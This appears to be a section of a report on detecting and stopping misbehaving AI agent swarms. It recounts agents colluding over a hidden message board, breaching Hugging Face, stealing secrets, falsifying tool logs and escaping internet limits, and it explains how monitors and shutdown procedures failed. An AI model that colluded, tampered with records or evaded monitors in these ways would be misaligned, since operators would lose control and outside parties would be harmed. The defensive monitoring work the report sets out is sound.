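In the committee experiments, agents wrote short messages, used no tools and chose between two options after four rounds. Coding agents in a software swarm work for hours, read thousands of lines of logs and make many small decisions, often without a vote that would make collusion definite. Probes trained on short inputs can fail badly on long ones, as Google's did, so we should not expect the detection rates from committees to hold for swarms.

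The code-review simulations of Mohsin and Rahman are closer to software work in subject but not in structure. In each, a board decides whether to merge a code change with a planted flaw, such as a missing access check. The board doesn't run the code or edit files, and the same researcher wrote the scenarios for both the committee and code-review tasks. The similar results on the two tasks therefore show that the findings don't depend on the topic, but they provide little evidence about agents that do the programming themselves.

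The difficulty with honest coordination probably does carry over. In a designed swarm, almost every subagent receives its own instructions from the orchestrator and works with others out of the user's sight. Under these conditions, the rebuilt AcMAS flagged 76% of honest agents and the decision probe made its worst mistakes. An operator would have to train and calibrate a probe on the swarm's own honest work before the probe's alarms were much evidence of collusion. If the operator can read the agents' instructions, checking them is also simpler than using a probe to infer that they exist.

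The same weakness may matter less for agents that are supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI's agents in July had no legitimate reason to coordinate, so even an alarm about honest coordination would have been worth investigating. Nobody has tested a probe for this purpose. The agents on the July board also received no secret instruction to collude, so they are more like the uninstructed agents that the probes mostly failed to detect. They stated their plans openly in messages that a text monitor could have read.

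A more direct test could use impossible coding tasks, on which every pass is a known cheat. Testers would have subagents review a teammate's cheat without telling them what to do, then compare activations between those that approve it and those that report it. Some reviewers will approve the cheat because they missed it, so the testers would also have to ask each one whether the code follows the specification. Only reviewers that recognise the cheat and approve it anyway would count as colluding.

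## Alarms, investigation and shutdown in practice

A detector prevents harm only if somebody acts on its alarms in time. OpenAI employees saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company's monitoring raised two alerts in the final two weeks. OpenAI did not call off the tests in response to any of these warnings.

### From the first sign to the last shutdown

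OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a detailed chronology. The table below arranges it as a record of detection.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no shutdown |
| 27 June | A cybersecurity monitoring tool reports scanning of the internal network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
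| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after agents overload the package store | Responders find that agents control the store, take it offline and rebuild it. Tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | The cybersecurity tool reports unusual account activity linked to the store | Responders start stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
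| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI blocks ExploitGym |

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, even though the responders of 27 June had already found that agents were using the package store as a message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why on-call staff let that run continue. A plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to do things that look like an attack, so a network scan seemed less alarming than it would have elsewhere.

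Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the May and June events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's own judgement varies slightly between two documents it published on the same day. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

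The delay on 19 July also gave agents time to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool, but an agent that had them might be able to silence later alarms.

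The shutdown involved more than ending the runs. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the known workloads of the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

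Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and had shut the agents out by 13 July. OpenAI made the connection a week later because the two companies' evidence overlapped. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where the agents kept their files. An operator therefore needs records of what its agents send out, and outsiders need someone to contact when they see suspicious traffic.

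AISI responded faster to its own incident. According to OpenAI, AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity about an hour later. However, its tests had been running since 25 July, so the fast response does not show that AISI detected the problem early.

### The safeguards that were switched off

A tool that detected suspicious network and account activity raised the alarms of 27 June and 19 July. It could report that something was scanning the network, but the agents' reasons were in their messages and chains of thought, which no automatic monitor checked.

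OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors but acknowledges that it did not run them on these evaluations. The agents lacked Codex's auto-review and the production system prompt, which tells a model to stay within bounds. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests.

Those classifiers would have been a poor way to find the misbehaving agents. Every agent in ExploitGym has to write an attack, and OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the models' answers as unsafe. Such flags can block the whole test, but they would not separate an agent that attacks its assigned target from one that attacks Hugging Face. The other three safeguards can separate them because they depend on what the agent is permitted to do.

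### Replaying the incident

OpenAI has since tested these three safeguards, partly on recorded runs from the incident and partly in a new evaluation.

- OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every trajectory OpenAI tested.
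- In a new evaluation, OpenAI measured how often a model doing ExploitGym tasks compromises systems that are off limits. With the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with a simpler research prompt.

The claim about paging is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. The first leak of Hugging Face's private data came early on 11 July, so a page more than a day earlier would have come within about 36 hours of the new message board's first post. But for its investigation, OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. OpenAI does not say how much the replayed monitor depended on that work, or how many false pages the same monitor would have sent about ordinary runs that week.

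The replay also cannot show how the security team would have responded to the page. On 27 June, people received an alarm, traced it to the right evaluation, learned about the message board and let the run continue.

Auto-review's result comes from recorded trajectories, in which an agent cannot react to being blocked. A live agent might have given up after a refusal or looked for a route that didn't require review. OpenAI does not say how many trajectories it tested or how it chose them.

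The third result needs the most careful interpretation. OpenAI describes the harness as that of Codex in its technical report and that of ChatGPT in its blog post, so it is unclear which product OpenAI tested. "Less than 1%" is also relative to a baseline that OpenAI does not publish. If the new prompt had reduced the 1,200 agents on the July board to 1% of that number, 12 would remain, and it took only one to start the board. But a request for help spreads less easily when few agents are inclined to answer it, so the effect on a swarm could be larger or smaller than on a single agent.

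Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these results. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before both reports were published on 26 August. METR thinks the hacking classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not test this.

A more convincing test would let outsiders choose the recordings. They could mix trajectories from the attack with several thousand honest ones, including honest hacking tests, and run them through a version of the monitor that OpenAI had finalized before the incident. The test would then measure both the time of the first correct page and the number of false pages.

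### Thirty minutes to notify, thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. After a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

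Under the new rule, on-call staff need a reason to let a run continue when the evidence is unclear. In June, they could let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run or approve a restart.

If notification and decision each take the full 30 minutes, a run can continue for an hour after the monitor finds a problem. On 19 July, a shutdown within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read OpenAI's secrets, which they did more than two and a half hours after it. An hour is also short compared with the almost 13 hours that agents took to spread through Hugging Face's systems. But it is far too long when a single command can delete a database, so such commands need review before they run.

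When OpenAI published the rules, it was still building a mechanism to end an evaluation if nobody answered a page. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

### The September incident

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the network's filters and used it to question a public chatbot. After a test question worked, it sent 18 more.

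According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

Business Standard, drawing on OpenAI's report, adds that the failure led to confusion over whether the run should have stopped. An automatic stop can evidently make people slower to act. Staff who expect the system to end dangerous runs by itself may assume that a run still going is safe. The system should therefore report to them whether it tried to stop the run and whether the attempt succeeded.

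Neither outlet gives the alert's severity level. If it was among the most severe, the response took about five times as long as the rule allows. The consequences were minor because the alert involved one agent asking a chatbot about a blog. In July, 53 agents gathered on the message board in slightly more time than this response took.

OpenAI had considered the run safe because it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the alert did not stop the run. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It also added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It decided not to resume training the model involved, even though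 the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Groups outside OpenAI also make such discoveries. TechSpot reports that Transluce, an AI research organisation, found signs that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the article appeared. An OpenAI agent also bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics site in June, but the authorities did not learn of it until September.

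### The price of an investigation

After an alarm, someone has to find out what happened. METR's investigation of the July swarm covered about 1,300 trajectories, many of them several million tokens long. Even if each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading all of them would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

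METR instead used AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed other agents. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits over six days, all provided for free by OpenAI. That is roughly $300 per trajectory, but a single pass over one trajectory would cost less, because the analysts went through the material repeatedly and also read the message board. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also had to switch off the model's hacking classifiers, which at first interfered with the analysis.

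The analysts produced well over 1,000 pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of trajectories. METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better instructions reduced but did not eliminate them.

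The analysts' tendency to take the agents' side is harder to correct, because a biased summary can be accurate in every detail. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first had been too harsh because other agents on the message board had approved the change, even though those agents were accomplices.

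METR found no evidence that its analysts lied, but could not rule it out. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents that colluded might have made collusion more salient to it. METR mainly guarded against this by checking samples by hand, which was slow because short excerpts made little sense without the surrounding text.

Small changes to an analyst's instructions could also alter the results considerably. When METR asked what share of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own records, the answer was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones that also included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. An investigator who reports such a figure should publish the exact question with it and have people label a random sample of the same trajectories.

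METR had better ways to check whether its data was complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the trajectories for the action that wrote each one. This indicated that well over 95% of the board's activity came from agents in its data, but because their trajectories had gaps, METR could see only a little over 90% of the activity. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, because OpenAI could not supply them in the time available. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI did retrieve.

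The agents began nearly all their messages with the same two letters, so METR could easily pick out about 1.2 million message entries from the roughly 20 million files and folders in that part of the store. Agents that wanted to hide from people would probably have been less consistent.

The selection of trajectories also affected the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to over-represent the worst agents. It supplied a broader set only on METR's third visit, when it provided nearly 1,200 trajectories chosen simply because the agents had used the board. METR expanded and revised its findings after each visit. An operator that logs every agent's actions with exact times could give investigators the broader set on the first day.

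### Records the agents could falsify

Investigators depend on accurate records, and some of the July agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 trajectories, about 7% of the total, that agents had made the record of a tool call differ from what the tool had done. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests. METR expects it missed some, partly because its AI analysts overlooked falsifications that it later found by other means.

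OpenAI appears to contradict this, saying that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR's data, which came from OpenAI, contained altered results. OpenAI may be referring to different logs from the ones METR read, or it may not have observed the same cases.

OpenAI could also mean that no agent changed a log after it was written. An unedited log can still give a monitor false information if a tool returned a false result and the system recorded it faithfully. METR found falsification of this kind but no case in which an agent successfully edited its earlier history. Operators need different solutions for these two problems.

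The operator can prevent later edits by immediately storing each entry on a separate system that the agents cannot reach. Each entry can also include a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Numbering the entries would also reveal gaps. This matters because most of METR's trajectories lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often after the system had reset the agent's working environment.

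Neither measure detects a false result that was recorded correctly. To detect one, the operator needs a second record from outside the agent's environment, such as the host computer's list of the programs it ran. Software can compare this list with the trajectory and raise an alarm when they disagree. The second record needs separate credentials and storage, because agents that take over the host could otherwise falsify both records. Agents gained control of a host machine in OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

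The July agents left other evidence of their falsifications. Their trajectories showed the preparations, and they discussed the plans openly in their reasoning. They showed no interest in altering that reasoning, so a monitor that read it from the beginning could have detected when the tool results were untrustworthy. This may not work for models that can control their reasoning better, such as Astra.

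### A hundred false alarms for four or five real ones

Suppose an operator has 10,000 runs, of which 10 are bad, and a monitor that does as well as Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe, with a recall of 45% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The operator could expect

10 × 0.45 = 4.5 true alarms

9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 23 would be genuine. At METR's average cost of roughly $300 per investigation, investigating the 104 alarms would cost about $31,000, compared with about $3 million for all 10,000 runs. But if the operator investigated only the alarms, they would miss more than half of the bad runs.

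A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones, about four true and five false alarms remain. It cannot recover the 5.5 bad runs that the probe missed, so the probe, which takes little compute, should have a low threshold. If a lower threshold raised the probe's recall to 80% and its false-alarm rate to 5%, the second check would have to examine about 500 runs instead of 104, and it would pass on about seven true alarms and 25 false ones.

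The calculation also assumes one decision per run. If the monitor instead checks each run every hour for a day, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, about 21% of honest runs will trigger at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁴, if the checks are independent), or about 2,100 in 10,000. An operator should therefore set the threshold based on the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

If the 10 bad runs belong to one swarm and the probe's misses are independent, the probe has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.55¹⁰) of catching at least one. Investigators who recognise that alarm as genuine could then follow the agent's messages to the other nine. But if the 10 agents are copies of one model, the probe may well miss all of them for the same reason.

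### A staged design for 1,000 agents

No single method both takes little enough compute to run on every agent and is accurate enough to justify stopping the swarm, so a practical design runs lightweight methods on all agents and compute-heavy ones on a few. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI moved in this direction in August by expanding its token-by-token monitoring. Lightweight classifiers read the model's activations, and a slower automated investigator examines anything unusual. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the models it monitors.

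The table shows how an operator could arrange such a system for 1,000 coding agents, five of which misbehave. The error rates are invented. The first stage catches 80% of bad agents and flags 5% of good ones, and the second catches 90% and flags 5%.

| Stage | Agents examined | Method | Agents passed on |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Cheap signals | 1,000 | Probe scores, permission records, resource use and links through shared services | 54, of which 4 are bad |
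| Full reading | 74 (the 54 plus 20 chosen at random) | A text monitor reads the whole trajectory, including the reasoning | About 7, of which 3 or 4 are bad |
| Investigation | About 7, plus agents in contact with them | A judge from another model family and a person | Cases that need a lasting stop |

Some signals should bypass these stages. The system should pause an agent immediately, without waiting for a score, when the agent uses a decoy credential, creates an administrator account without approval or leaves messages for agents that are supposed to be isolated. A person should then decide whether to resume it. A pause that preserves the agent's work does little harm if the alarm is false, so the operator can use it more freely than a permanent shutdown.

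The random sample can catch misconduct that the first-stage signals were not designed to detect. One sample of 20 has a 2% chance of including the one bad agent that the first stage missed. If the operator draws a new sample every hour, the chance that the monitor reads that agent's trajectory within a day rises to about 40%. The operator can also use the samples to estimate how often the first stage misses bad agents, which is impossible from flagged agents alone.

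At the investigation stage, the operator should combine each suspect's trajectory with the record of which agents exchanged files and messages with it, because seven apparently separate suspects may turn out to be one group. The investigator should also compare the trajectory with the outside record of what the machine did, since the earlier stages may have relied on falsified results.

The judge should come from a different model family than the agents, since METR's experience shows that a model can readily adopt the viewpoint of agents like itself. The evidence for this precaution is only suggestive. METR did not report a comparison with another company's model, which might have made the same mistakes, and in Vaid's puzzle experiments a model reliably rejected cheats by its own copies. An operator can test candidate judges on trajectories with planted misconduct, including some in which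 other agents approve the act, to see which judges treat that approval as an excuse. Using another company's model may mean sending that company confidential code, so some operators will need a judge they can run on their own servers.

A swarm needs several levels of shutdown. The mildest pauses one agent, the next freezes a group's credentials, and the most drastic halts the whole swarm, including scheduled jobs and any process that could start new agents. The July attack continued after a large share of its agents had stopped, so if agents have been exchanging help over an unsanctioned channel, the operator should pause all of them before working out which ones are responsible. Staff should save the records before cleaning up, then remove the accounts, keys and notes that a later agent could use.

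Each level needs a named person with the authority to use it, and a default action if nobody responds. For example, the system could pause the suspected agents after 30 minutes unless someone has recorded a reason to continue.

The operator can test all this with harmless drills. Staff plant a fake violation in a working swarm and measure the time to the first alarm, to the first human response and to the last action by any agent. The time to the last action matters most because an agent may keep running after the dashboard lists it as stopped. In some drills, the operator should make the automatic stop fail to test whether staff can halt the swarm by hand within the limit or lose hours to confusion, as happened in September.
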